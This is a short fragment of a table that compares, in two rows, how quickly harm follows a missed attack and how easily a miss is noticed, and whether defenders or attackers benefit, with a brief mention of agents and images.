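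| Harm after a miss | Often immediate | Usually needs further steps | Defenders, except with some agents and images |
| Noticing a miss | An explosion is obvious | There may be no sign | Attackers |
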